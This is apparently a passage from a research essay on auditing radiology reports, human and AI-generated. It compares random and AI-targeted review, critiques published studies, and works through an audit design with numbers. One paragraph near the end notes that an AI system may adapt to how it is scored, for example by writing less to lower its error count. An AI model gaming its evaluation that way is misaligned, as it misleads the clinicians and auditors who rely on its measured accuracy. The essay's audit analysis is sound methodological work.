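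Radiologists sent 412 alerts, of which 206 were follow-ups on earlier reports. Trinh and colleagues counted every follow-up as a potential learning opportunity, which gives a rate of 50%. Among the 4,861 scored reviews, they counted the 26 with scores of 3 or 4, a rate of 0.53%. They describe this as a 94-fold difference.

The 50% is the share of messages that were follow-ups, not an error rate. If radiologists had sent another 400 messages of praise, it would have dropped to about 25% without any change in the number of errors found. The other main result, how often radiologists added a correction or supplement (an addendum) to a report, is more meaningful. They did so for 23 of the 206 reports with follow-up alerts (11.2%) and 13 of the 4,861 scored reports (0.27%). The rate was 41 times as high for reports with alerts, but the number of reports with addenda differed by only ten.

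Those ten reports still matter, and the tool probably took less time than the reviews, although nobody timed the alerts. At the Bern average of about a minute per review, 4,861 reviews would take 82 hours, or more than six hours for each addendum.

### Why neither contrast is a fair test

Radiologists had already found the errors in the targeted cases before submitting them. They noticed a missed tumour while reading a later scan, or heard from a surgeon. The 68% rate of serious errors among these cases therefore mostly confirms that radiologists had recognised the errors they submitted. ARRS's *Electronic Peer Learning Tool Shown to Outperform Traditional Peer Review* (2018), a press release from the society that published the second study, nevertheless treats the two rates as a measure of which method is better.

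The random sample was not screened this way, so its percentage was bound to be low. If 1% of a department's reports contain a significant error, even perfect reviewers would find errors in only 1% of a random sample. Neither study counted the reports that radiologists looked at but did not submit, and that count is needed to compare the two methods fairly.

A fair test would apply both methods to the same set of reports and compare how many errors each finds per hour of review. MD Anderson's comparison of voluntary and compulsory reviews came closer to this, and the gap in scores of 3 or 4 was only threefold.

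### Letting software choose the cases

Submissions depend on someone happening to notice the error. Since about 2020, several hospitals have instead used AI to search systematically for suspicious reports. One program analyses the images for a particular finding, such as a blood clot in the lung, and a second checks whether the finished report mentions it. A radiologist then examines the cases where the results differ, usually those where the first program detected the finding but the report does not mention it.

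An early version of the software at Duke University compared 2,573 chest CT scans with their reports and picked out 136 possible disagreements about suspicious liver lesions. Radiologists confirmed 13 missed lesions, or about one for every ten cases they reviewed, according to Health Imaging's *Might AI automation improve peer review?*. According to AuntMinnie's *AI speeds up peer review by flagging potential missed reads*, the researchers argued that such a system can cover more cases than people could and selects them without regard to who wrote the report, so friendship can't influence the choice.

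In *Cross-Check QA*, Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023) used a much narrower trigger. Their system flagged a scan for review only if the AI result was positive, the report was negative, and the radiologist had never opened the AI result. Of more than 111,000 CT scans, 46 met all three conditions, and 26 of those were real misses. The narrow trigger wasted little time, but it excluded every case in which a radiologist looked at a correct AI result and wrongly dismissed it.

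Four studies from 2025 and 2026 give enough detail to compare the number of cases screened, flags raised and misses confirmed. They mainly evaluated the software, but each also shows what a department would get by using it to choose cases for review.

| Study | Scans screened | Cases for human review | Misses confirmed | Reviews per miss | Check of scans that nobody flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
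| Ambrogio and colleagues, 2025 | 5,042 chest CTs for lung clots | 93 (1.8%) | 11 | 8 | 106 scans, 3 clots found |
| Brin and colleagues, 2025 | 1,534 heart CTs for lung clots | 17 (1.1%) | 10 | 2 | None |
| Järlevi and colleagues, 2026, best of three products | 3,902 head CTs for bleeding | Up to 56 (1.4%) | 17 | 3 | None |
| Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues, 2026 | 650 chest CTs for lung nodules | 546 (84%) | 2 | 273 | None |

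Brin, Gilat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, looked for lung clots on scans that doctors had ordered to examine the heart. One program analyzed the images and marked 27 scans. A second program searched the radiologists' reports and found a clot mentioned for only 10 of those scans. An experienced chest radiologist and a radiology resident, who did not know either program's result, examined the 17 mismatches together and confirmed clots in 12. In two of the 12, the original radiologist had reported the clot and the second program had overlooked it. Radiologists had missed the other ten, nearly half of the 22 confirmed clots, and all ten were in the smaller branches of the arteries.

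The Stockholm study comes close to a fair test of targeted selection against random sampling. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three products on the same head CTs. An on-call doctor, usually a resident, had read each scan first, and a qualified radiologist had read it again within days. The first readers missed 24 bleeds. The best product, from Aidoc, marked 17 of them and raised 39 false alarms, so a department would have had to check at most 56 scans to find the 17. A random draw of 56 scans from the same set would have contained one of the first readers' misses about a third of the time.

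The other two products each caught 3 of the 24 misses, according to one of the paper's tables, although another table implies that one of them caught 6. Each also raised around 100 false alarms. A department using either product would have done up to 36 reviews for each miss it found and left at least three-quarters of the first reader's misses undiscovered.

### When most flags are false

Selecting scans by their disagreement with an AI tool worked poorly for lung nodules. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI tool with radiologists' reports at Massachusetts General Hospital and found disagreement about the presence, number, size, type or location of nodules in 546 of 650 scans. In 340 of these, the disagreement could have affected the patient's care. An experienced chest radiologist reviewed the 546 and agreed with the original report in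 all but two. Because the comparison selected 84% of the scans, a random sample would have found misses almost as efficiently.

Two features of that study may have made the radiologists look better than they were. The adjudicator could see the original report, which tends to encourage agreement. The reporting radiologists had also seen the AI output, so in many disagreements they had presumably considered its suggestion and rejected it. A disagreement is more informative when the radiologist hasn't seen the AI output.

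Reports themselves cause false flags because the program that reads them has to turn prose into a yes or a no. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, used nine language models to decide whether the reports on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals described bleeding inside the skull. Two radiologists read 1,726 of the reports, mainly those that conflicted with the image software. They couldn't classify 236 (14%) because the wording was ambiguous or the report contained only a phrase like "no change". The models often misclassified a bruise on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

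A confirmed flag may also be of little use to the patient. In *Worthwhile or Not?* (2025), AI found 63 of 67 possible brain aneurysms that routine MRI reports had left out. Specialists considered 14 of the 63 certain and 15 likely, and thought the other 34 were unlikely to be aneurysms. Most were 2 to 4 mm across. Counting all 63 as misses would make the radiologists look far worse than counting only the 14 certain ones.

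Some programs check only the text, so they can catch a report that says "left" in one line and "right" in the next, but not a nodule that the radiologist never mentioned. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) tested language models as proofreaders on 1,000 reports. Because errors were rare, most of the flags from a single pass were false. Adding a step to extract the relevant text and another to check each flag cut the reports needing human review from 192 to 88, and the combined cost of computing and reviewers' pay from $9.72 to $5.58 per 1,000 reports.

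### Errors that the software and the radiologist both miss

Three of the four studies in the table never checked the scans that both the software and the radiologists had passed. There were 3,517 such scans in Stockholm. Brin and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for their software but warn that their study design may have inflated it, because a clot missed by both the software and the radiologist would not have been counted.

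In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025) did check some of the scans that the software had passed, at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London. Two radiologists read 107 of these, chosen at random and mixed with the 93 scans that the software had flagged. They didn't know which scans had been flagged, and a third radiologist settled their disagreements. They confirmed clots in 81 of the flagged scans, including the 11 that the original reports had missed. They also found clots in 3 of the 106 usable scans that the software had passed.

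The study gives the software's sensitivity as 96.4%, or 81 out of 84. That calculation treats all 4,842 scans that nobody re-read as free of clots. But the 106 re-read scans were a random sample of the 4,948 unflagged scans. If the whole group had clots at the sample's rate of 3 in 106, about 140 of the unflagged scans had one, and the sensitivity would be 81 out of 221, or 37%.

With only three clots in the sample, this projection is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 missed clots to about 400, or a sensitivity between 17% and 73%. A total of 221 clots would mean that 4.4% of patients had one, which is higher than the 1.3% to 2.6% in most earlier studies, so the true number of missed clots is probably towards the lower end of the interval. Even so, the highest sensitivity in the interval is far below 96.4%. If the 106 scans had contained no clots, the rule of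 three would still have given an upper limit of 140 in the unflagged group.

Other evidence suggests that software and radiologists overlook the same things. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Aidoc's programs at 17 facilities in Atlanta. On 37,191 routine scans, the software missed 121 of the 457 clots that radiologists reported. On scans ordered specifically to look for clots, it detected 99.3% of the largest ones but only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches, where radiologists also miss the most. Because the study treated the radiologists' reports as correct, it can't show how many clots both missed.

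Breast cancers diagnosed after a negative mammogram provide a small but direct test of whether AI can find missed cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) includes 18 women whose cancer was diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that the radiologist had read as negative. The AI marked the right place in only 3 of the 18, so a department using it to look for missed cancers would have found few of these. The women had earlier breast surgery or markers left from a biopsy, which can make mammograms harder to read, and MRI found half of the cancers, so some may not have been visible on the mammogram.

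### Estimating and finding

Suppose a department issues 100,000 reports a year and 1,000 contain a significant error. A random sample of 2,000 would include about 20 of them. That is enough to make a reasonable estimate of the department's error rate, after correcting for reviewers' mistakes, but it leaves about 980 patients with errors in reports that nobody has reviewed. If one radiologist made five grave errors among 10,000 reports, a 3% sample would have a 14% chance of including any of them.

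Of the two methods, only random selection supports comparisons over time or between groups. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025) used it to compare reports that radiologists wrote with and without an AI draft. The researchers calculated the sample size in advance, sampled equally from each radiologist's work, and did not tell the raters who wrote each report or whether AI had helped. If they had reviewed only reports that drew complaints, a difference between the groups could have come from differences in who complained.

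Software that picks out mismatches could find many more of the 1,000 errors, but only for the findings it is built to detect. Its count of confirmed misses is not an error rate, and it would rise if the vendor made the program more sensitive, even if the radiologists' reading hadn't changed. The count is also unsuitable for ranking radiologists, because one who reads many scans for lung clots has more chances to be caught than one who reads knee scans.

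A department that uses both methods should record how each case was selected and keep the targeted cases out of its random error rate. It can combine the two into one estimate only if it knows each report's chance of selection. It should also randomly sample the reports that the software didn't flag, and expect to need a large sample. If the software leaves 98,000 reports unflagged and reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 300, the rest could still contain nearly 1,000 errors.

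## Which findings carry over to AI outputs

The limits on a random sample are statistical, so they apply equally to reports by radiologists and reports by software. Most of the other findings about peer review concern how reviewers behave, which may change when no colleague wrote the text. Radiology allows an unusually direct test because vision–language models, which produce text from images, now write the same kind of reports as radiologists, and researchers have scored both on RADPEER's scale.

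In the table, "measured" means researchers have observed the effect with AI outputs. "Plausible" means reasoning or related evidence supports it, and "untested" means the evidence doesn't yet support or contradict it.

| Finding from radiology | What to expect with AI outputs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree about which reports contain errors | Similar disagreement, perhaps more as the AI improves | Measured, in medicine |
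| Reading the first report makes its errors harder to notice | The same with AI drafts | Measured for people who use drafts, plausible for auditors |
| Reviewers go easy on colleagues | Less leniency, except from staff with a stake in the system | Plausible |
| Each radiologist receives too few reviews to judge | Reviewers can judge one version of a model within months | Plausible |
| Two readers overlook the same findings | A model reviewer overlooks some of the audited model's errors | Plausible |
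| Readers miss more when abnormalities are rare | Unclear for model reviewers | Untested |

### AI reports on RADPEER's scale

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, compared five models with radiologists at Seoul National University Hospital. The 478 patients had come to the emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms, and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Each model wrote a report from the X-ray alone. For each patient, three chest specialists then scored the five model reports and one a radiologist had written at the time. They saw the reports in random order and did not know who or what had written them.

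| Source of the report | Score of 3b | Score of 2b or 3b | Kappa for 3b | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 0.21 | 5 |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 0.07 | 10 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 0.22 | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 0.38 | 19 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 0.35 | 46 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 0.47 | 32 |

An AI error rate means little to an auditor unless the same reviewers also score human work on the same cases. The radiologists' 13.9% is far above the usual 0.2–0.8% for scores of 3 or 4 in routine peer review. The Seoul patients were sicker than most, and the readers weren't scoring a colleague they could identify. The readers rated AIRead's reports better than the radiologists', but if they had scored only AIRead's, its 5.3% might have looked many times worse than a radiologist's usual rate.

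AIRead's lead over the radiologists is less secure than the scores suggest. Measured against the CT scans, its reports missed cloudy areas of lung in 57 of the 257 patients who had them, while the radiologists' reports missed them in 101. But AIRead also reported such areas in 65 of the 221 patients who had none, compared with 33 for the radiologists. A strike by junior doctors increased senior radiologists' workload for part of the period. At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, the company behind AIRead. The readers could also have guessed the source of many reports, since the radiologists typically wrote five words and MedGemma produced 275.

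The models sometimes invented content, which radiologists almost never do. Lim and colleagues defined a hallucination as information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. The readers found hallucinations in 0.1% of the radiologists' reports, 0.3% of AIRead's, and 5.4% to 17.4% of the other models'. RADPEER has no score for this, so an audit of AI reports needs a separate category for invented content.

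A larger study at the Mayo Clinic gave a less favourable result for AI. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested MAIRA-X, a model built by Mayo and Microsoft. Nine radiologists reviewed 600 chest X-rays, half of them chosen to include more of the rarer tubes and catheters. Three radiologists read each report without knowing its source. They found critical errors in 3.0% of the original reports and 4.6% of the AI reports. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0057), although the abstract describes the rates as comparable. The reviewers would have left 84.5% of the original reports and 79.4% of the AI reports unchanged.

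Results vary with the task as well as the model. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, blinded readers rated human-written lumbar spine MRI reports well above a language model's. The board-certified reader gave the human conclusions a median score of 4 and the model's conclusions a 2. A systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, describes a chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. The study collected 8,580 ratings of each type of report.

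Acceptance rates also depend on how much editing is allowed. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a Korean study in which radiologists accepted more than 85% of AI reports, while RSNA cites another in which chest specialists accepted 64% without modification. A study in Seoul found a similar gap for AIRead alone. Readers considered 84.5% of its reports acceptable with minor revisions, but only 58.2% acceptable as written.

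### Better reports are harder to agree about

The specialists who scored known discrepancies for Bender and colleagues agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, and the Seoul readers agreed little more than that on human-written reports. The Seoul readers agreed least on AIRead's reports. In the supplement, Lim and colleagues report that all three readers gave the same verdict on 86% of AIRead's reports, but most of those were reports that none of them scored 3b.

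The published figures imply that between 67 and 70 of AIRead's 478 reports received a 3b from at least one reader, and at least 58 of those from only one. If one reader gave an AIRead report a 3b, another reader had about a 12% chance of doing the same. The chance was 32% for radiologists' reports and 70% for Lingshu's. Counting only errors that at least two readers recognised would reduce AIRead's rate from 5.3% to below 2%.

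Lingshu's worst errors, such as missing all nine collapsed lungs, were probably easy to recognise. A better model makes fewer such errors, so a larger share of what remains is open to dispute. The fall in kappa means that a single reviewer's flag is weaker evidence of an error when the AI is good. It doesn't prove that reviewers judge good reports less consistently, because kappa also tends to fall when a score is rare.

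At Mayo, 82% of the flagged errors were flagged by only one of the three reviewers. Kendall's W for the overall scores was 0.44. Sharma and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but with three raters it corresponds to an average correlation between reviewers of only about 0.16.

The three most senior Mayo radiologists later re-examined every case with a critical flag and decided by majority. The rate of critical errors fell from 4.7% to 3.1% for AI reports and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the radiologists' original reports. The gap barely changed in percentage points, but the AI's rate went from about one and a half times the radiologists' rate to more than two and a half times. A department's estimate of how much worse its AI is than its staff will therefore depend on whether it uses single reviewers or a panel. Because the panel checked only flagged reports, both of the panel's rates may be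 too low.

All these readers were judging images, which leave a lot of room for interpretation. Experts who audit AI outputs in other professions might agree more often when they can run a program or look up a legal citation. But they might agree no more often than radiologists do about whether a piece of advice left out something important.

### Missing errors in a draft

A reviewer who reads an AI output before forming an opinion is like a radiologist who checks a colleague's reading of an image with the report in view. The best evidence on the effects of seeing the output first comes from doctors who used AI suggestions in their own work.

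PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues with 20 primary care physicians. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of these drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy.

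Wrong suggestions also mislead radiologists about images. A review article, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so a real product might be wrong less often or in more obvious ways.

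The format of an AI's suggestion may also affect how often experts repeat its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 25–31% of the time if they saw a single diagnosis, about 30% if they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 63–80% if they saw a ranked list of five. Some would have made the same mistake without advice. GPT-4 also got different cases wrong depending on the format, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. Over all 20 cases, radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no advice.

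Other studies found that human review worked well. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 discharge notes drafted for emergency patients. One draft described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six physicians deleted the claim. Only the least experienced left it in. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) found that radiologists worked faster with simulated AI drafts without losing accuracy, though it tested only three readers on 20 chest CT scans.

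These results are easier to reconcile if physicians notice some types of error more easily than others. A physician who treated the patient will notice when a draft mentions a splint that never existed. Omissions are harder to notice, as *For the record* also describes. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) offers some support. A language model counted 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used, and 0.69 among the 1,438 they discarded. Clinicians were evidently rejecting many bad drafts, including those with the wrong patient's name or data. But a few subtle faults, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The differences were at most about one percentage point, or one or two of the 132 drafts used.

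Clinicians also don't check everything AI drafts for them. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, they said they verified 70% of it on average, and those who trusted the tools more verified less. The clinicians may have concentrated on the passages most likely to be wrong.

Auditors have no message to send and no patient waiting, so they may search harder than these doctors did. But errors were common in several of the experiments, affecting 22% of the drafts in Biro's and 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's. If errors in AI outputs are as rare as cancers on screening mammograms, auditors may catch an even smaller share than the doctors did.

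### Who wants the AI to look good

Much of the reason for being lenient with a colleague disappears when software wrote the report. A model can't take offence, retaliate or lose hospital privileges, and the reviewer has no working relationship with it to protect. Argy's impression of how radiologists treat outside scans suggests that reviewers are more candid about people they don't work with, but none of the studies described here isolated the effect. To measure it, researchers would have to show reviewers the same reports, randomly labelled as the work of a colleague or an AI system, and compare the scores. The AI label could also make reviewers too harsh if they dislike the technology or fear for their jobs.

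People who audit AI outputs may have loyalties other than to a colleague. An executive who chose an expensive system may not want to hear that it performs badly, and the engineers who built it will be reluctant to call a disputed output an error. Research has the same problem, since the Seoul and Mayo studies both had authors connected with a model being tested.

A small experiment shows how a reviewer's stake might be measured. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians 200 cancer CT reports, each with several versions of the impression, the short summary at the end. The four radiologists who had written the originals slightly preferred their own impressions to those of an AI model trained on the hospital's reports, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Three independent radiologists had no preference (p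 = 0.78). Some of the researchers also had a stake, because they work for Rad AI, an AI company.

### One model, many reports

A hospital with ten radiologists spreads its reviews across the work of ten people with different habits. If a single model writes all the reports, every review is evidence about that model. With accurate reviewers, a department that does 2,000 reviews a year could tell whether the model's error rate was 2% or 1% in less than five months, compared with four years for one of the ten radiologists.

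Pooling reports works only if they come from the same version of the model under similar conditions. MAIRA-2, an earlier public model, scored at least ten percentage points below MAIRA-X on several automated measures at Mayo. Sharma and colleagues conclude that MAIRA-2 did not generalise well to Mayo's scans, although MAIRA-X had the advantage of training on Mayo data. A low error rate at one hospital is therefore limited evidence about the error rate at another, even when both use the same software.

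A model's errors are also more likely to repeat. Suppose a model always misreads X-rays of patients with a certain implant, who make up one patient in a thousand. Among 100,000 reports, 100 will contain the same error. A random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one of these patients, and a department would need to review about 3,000 reports to have a 95% chance. The sample still gives a fair estimate of the past error rate, but the rate could rise quickly if a new clinic sent the hospital many more patients with the implant.

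Repetition also makes errors easier to correct. After a reviewer finds one of the 100 errors, the department can search its records for other patients with the implant and correct their reports. It can't search as easily for other errors when a tired radiologist misses a nodule, because the next miss may have nothing in common with the first.

A new version could fix the fault with implants and introduce another one. If the vendor updates the model every three months and the department reviews 100 reports a month, each version gets about 300 reviews. Even if reviewers find no errors in those 300, that version's true error rate could be as high as 1%. Reviews of the old version may suggest where to look, but they can't establish the new version's error rate.

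Software is much easier to retest than radiologists are. A department can run each new version on old cases with known answers before using it, much as Lim and colleagues ran five models on the same 478 X-rays. Asking ten radiologists to re-read hundreds of old scans after every change in their working conditions would be far too expensive. But testing on old cases can't reveal faults in kinds of work the department has only just started doing.

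### How the ACR monitors AI tools

The ACR already pools results from many hospitals in Assess-AI, a national registry for AI tools that interpret medical images. According to the ACR, it covers 12 uses, including detecting bleeding in the skull, lung clots, collapsed lungs and misplaced tubes. The registry works in five steps:

1. The hospital sends the AI tool's result, the radiologist's report and details of the scan, after removing information that identifies the patient.
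2. A language model reads the report and answers a narrow question, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the skull.
3. The registry compares that answer with the AI tool's result and records whether they agree.
4. The hospital can follow its agreement rate over time, compare it with other hospitals, and separate the results by scanner and software version.
5. Where the two disagree, a local reviewer can open the images, the report and the AI result to find out why.

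Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, advise hospitals to check the results monthly and set thresholds that trigger an investigation. They think temporary changes in performance are most likely after a scanner upgrade or a new model version. The ACR also tells hospitals, in a practice parameter approved in 2026, to keep a list of the versions in use and decide in advance when to stop using a tool.

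ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* call the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because software infers it and no radiologist has checked it. Even if the model read the report perfectly, it would recover only the radiologist's opinion. Assess-AI therefore measures agreement between the AI tool and the radiologist, as RADPEER measures agreement between two radiologists. If the tool finds a clot that the radiologist missed, the registry records only a disagreement, and somebody has to look at the scan to learn which was right. If both miss the clot, the registry records agreement, which gives nobody a reason to check the scan.

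The measure becomes less reliable when radiologists see the AI result before they write the report. Suppose 50 scans show bleeding, and the AI tool misses 10. Without the tool, the radiologists would have reported bleeding on all 50, but after seeing its negative results they also miss 4 of the 10. The registry then lists 46 scans with bleeding, of which the tool caught 40, so its sensitivity appears to be 87% when it is really 80%.

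The overall agreement rate can also mislead. If 2% of scans show bleeding, a broken tool that never raises an alert will agree with 98% of correct reports. The dashboard also shows how often the tool reports a finding, which should expose a fault this large. A small increase in the number of tiny bleeds missed by a working tool would be much harder to notice.

These problems would be worse for AI that writes whole reports. When a radiologist edits and signs an AI draft, the signed report contains many of the AI's judgements. Comparing the two versions would show how much the radiologist changed, but it would count every error the radiologist overlooked as correct.

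### Using models as reviewers

Human review is slow, so many researchers now use language models to check AI reports. Models are already good at finding simple errors in text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues in which GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors planted in 200 reports, such as omissions, misspellings and left-right mix-ups. Senior radiologists caught 89.3%, while less experienced doctors caught 80.0%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds and cost $0.03 per report, compared with 25.1 seconds and $0.42 for the fastest human.

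Checking a report for clinical errors requires something to compare it with. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match each finding in an AI report with those in a radiologist's report. On one set of chest X-ray reports, and for significant errors in CT reports of the chest and abdomen, the model agreed with radiologists as well as they agreed with one another. Radiologists who checked its work on 60 studies confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. That suggests it raised few false alarms, but the figure doesn't measure what share of all errors it found.

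RadMatch treats the radiologist's report as the truth, so if the AI reports a tumour that the radiologist missed, RadMatch counts it as a false finding. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer* describes the same limit in its own check, in which two senior radiologists reviewed a language model's scores for 18 pairs of reports. The paper notes that this tested only the comparison of texts, and that establishing the truth would require experts to read the MRI scans again.

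*RadRef* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring reports without a reference report. Two radiologists marked the false findings and omissions in 100 AI reports and the 100 human reports on the same X-rays. RadRef's scores matched their judgment of which report was better in 63% of cases, or 68.5% with different settings, compared with about 50% for guessing. For the number of omissions, the correlation (Kendall's tau) between RadRef and the radiologists was 0.30. The correlation between the two radiologists was only 0.39, so a metric could match it and still be unreliable.

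A model reviewer may also share weaknesses with the model it audits. Three of the five models in the Seoul study were trained on the same public collection of chest X-rays, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes. The CT scans showed fluid around the heart in 59 patients. MedGemma reported three of these cases, and the radiologists and the other four models reported none. None of them reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through the lungs). Both conditions are hard to see on an X-ray, so these failures don't show that shared training was responsible. But a reviewer that missed the same conditions would have passed these reports, whatever the cause.

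Suppose an audited model makes 100 errors and a model reviewer normally catches 80% of errors. If 40 of the 100 come from a weakness the models share, and the reviewer catches only 10% of those, it will find 52 errors in all. Planted errors might not reveal this shortfall. If people create them by deleting a sentence or swapping left and right, the reviewer could still catch 80% of them.

Scoring by error count can also reward a model for writing less, and an AI system, like a person, may adapt to how it is scored. Corbière and colleagues found that, for most of the AI models they tested on CT scans, the models' reports had a larger number of significant errors than a standard "normal" report written without using the images, because the models' false findings outnumbered the real ones they reported correctly.

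It is unclear whether model reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, as radiologists do with cancers. A model that checks each report separately isn't affected by having just checked 200 sound ones, but its training data may have included few examples of the rarest errors. At Mayo, MAIRA-X's reports were markedly worse than radiologists' at identifying misplaced tubes and catheters. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to how rarely misplaced ones appeared in the training data. MAIRA-X was writing reports, not reviewing them, but a reviewer trained on similar data could have the same weakness.

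High overall agreement with experts does not show that a model reviewer catches grave errors. In a test on 1,000 reports, it could miss the only five grave errors and still agree with the experts on the other 995, or 99.5%. Even if it caught all five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to grave errors would run from 48% to 100%.

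## An audit design for high-volume AI output, with numbers

Suppose a company's AI system writes a million summaries of medical records a month, and the company can pay doctors to check a few thousand of them. The inputs below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Summaries with a serious error | 1%, or 10,000 a month |
| Reviewers' sensitivity | 60% |
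| Reviewers' specificity | 99% |
| Automated checker | Flags 5% of summaries, which hold 70% of the serious errors |
| Panel of three senior doctors | Always right |

The company knows only that its checker flags 5%. The audit has to estimate the rest.

### Defining an error and a decision

The company should define a serious error before it draws a sample. A serious error might be anything a summary omits, invents or distorts that would probably change a doctor's next decision. This definition is based on harm, whereas RADPEER's original scale rated misses by how avoidable they were.

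The definition and the person applying it can affect an estimate more than the sample size does. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, estimated how much of $126.4 billion in private grants to US colleges was for research, based on the short purpose each donor wrote on a tax form. Three people read the same 651 texts using the same written rules, and all three agreed on 77% of them. Changing the reader moved the estimated total by $3.93 billion, or 2.7 times the sampling interval. More data would not have settled that disagreement. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes that the usual statistical corrections address wrong labels but tend not to address the choice of definition.

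The company also needs to decide what it will do with the result. Suppose it will withdraw any version of the system with a serious error rate above 2%. If the true rate is 1%, a few thousand reviews can usually show that it is below the limit. If the limit were 1.25%, the company would need about 10,600 random reviews, even with perfect reviewers, for an 80% chance of detecting that a version at that limit was worse than the normal 1%.

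### A simple random sample

The company draws 2,000 summaries at random, and about 20 of them contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 12 of those 20 and also flag 20 of the 1,980 sound summaries, so they report 32 errors, or 1.6% of the sample.

The panel examines the 32 flagged outputs and rejects the 20 false alarms, leaving 12 confirmed errors, or 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.05%. This estimate is too low because the reviewers passed eight other errors, which nobody has rechecked. Dividing by the reviewers' sensitivity of 60% gives 1.0%, with an interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.75%, so the company can keep the system.

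The panel is worth its cost because it removes the need to know the reviewers' specificity. Without it, the company would have to use the full correction formula, which can give a badly wrong estimate if the assumed specificity is off by half a percentage point.

### Measuring the reviewers with planted errors

To estimate sensitivity, the company mixes 200 summaries with known serious errors into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers catch 120, their estimated sensitivity is 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. The corrected error rate would be 1.1% at 53% sensitivity and 0.9% at 67%.

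The final interval should include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this, for a language model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. The researchers redrew the sample, the sensitivity and the specificity at random 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results. In the company's case, the interval would widen only slightly, to about 0.5–1.8%, because most of the uncertainty comes from having found just 12 real errors. For the same reason, reviewing more summaries would narrow the interval much more than planting more errors would.

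The planted errors raise the share of faulty summaries in the queue from 1% to 10%. Reviewers may then search harder, as radiologists seem to do when cancers are common. That would matter if the company wanted to know how well doctors catch errors in everyday work. The audit only requires that reviewers catch planted and real errors at the same rate, and both are in the same queue. The company has to keep planting errors for the whole month and expect some extra false alarms.

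It matters more that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, the company will divide 0.6% by 0.8 and report an error rate of 0.75% when the true rate is 1%. Evans and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing cancers of different types and levels of difficulty. The company could plant errors from complaints, earlier audits and second reviews, including some that a first reviewer missed.

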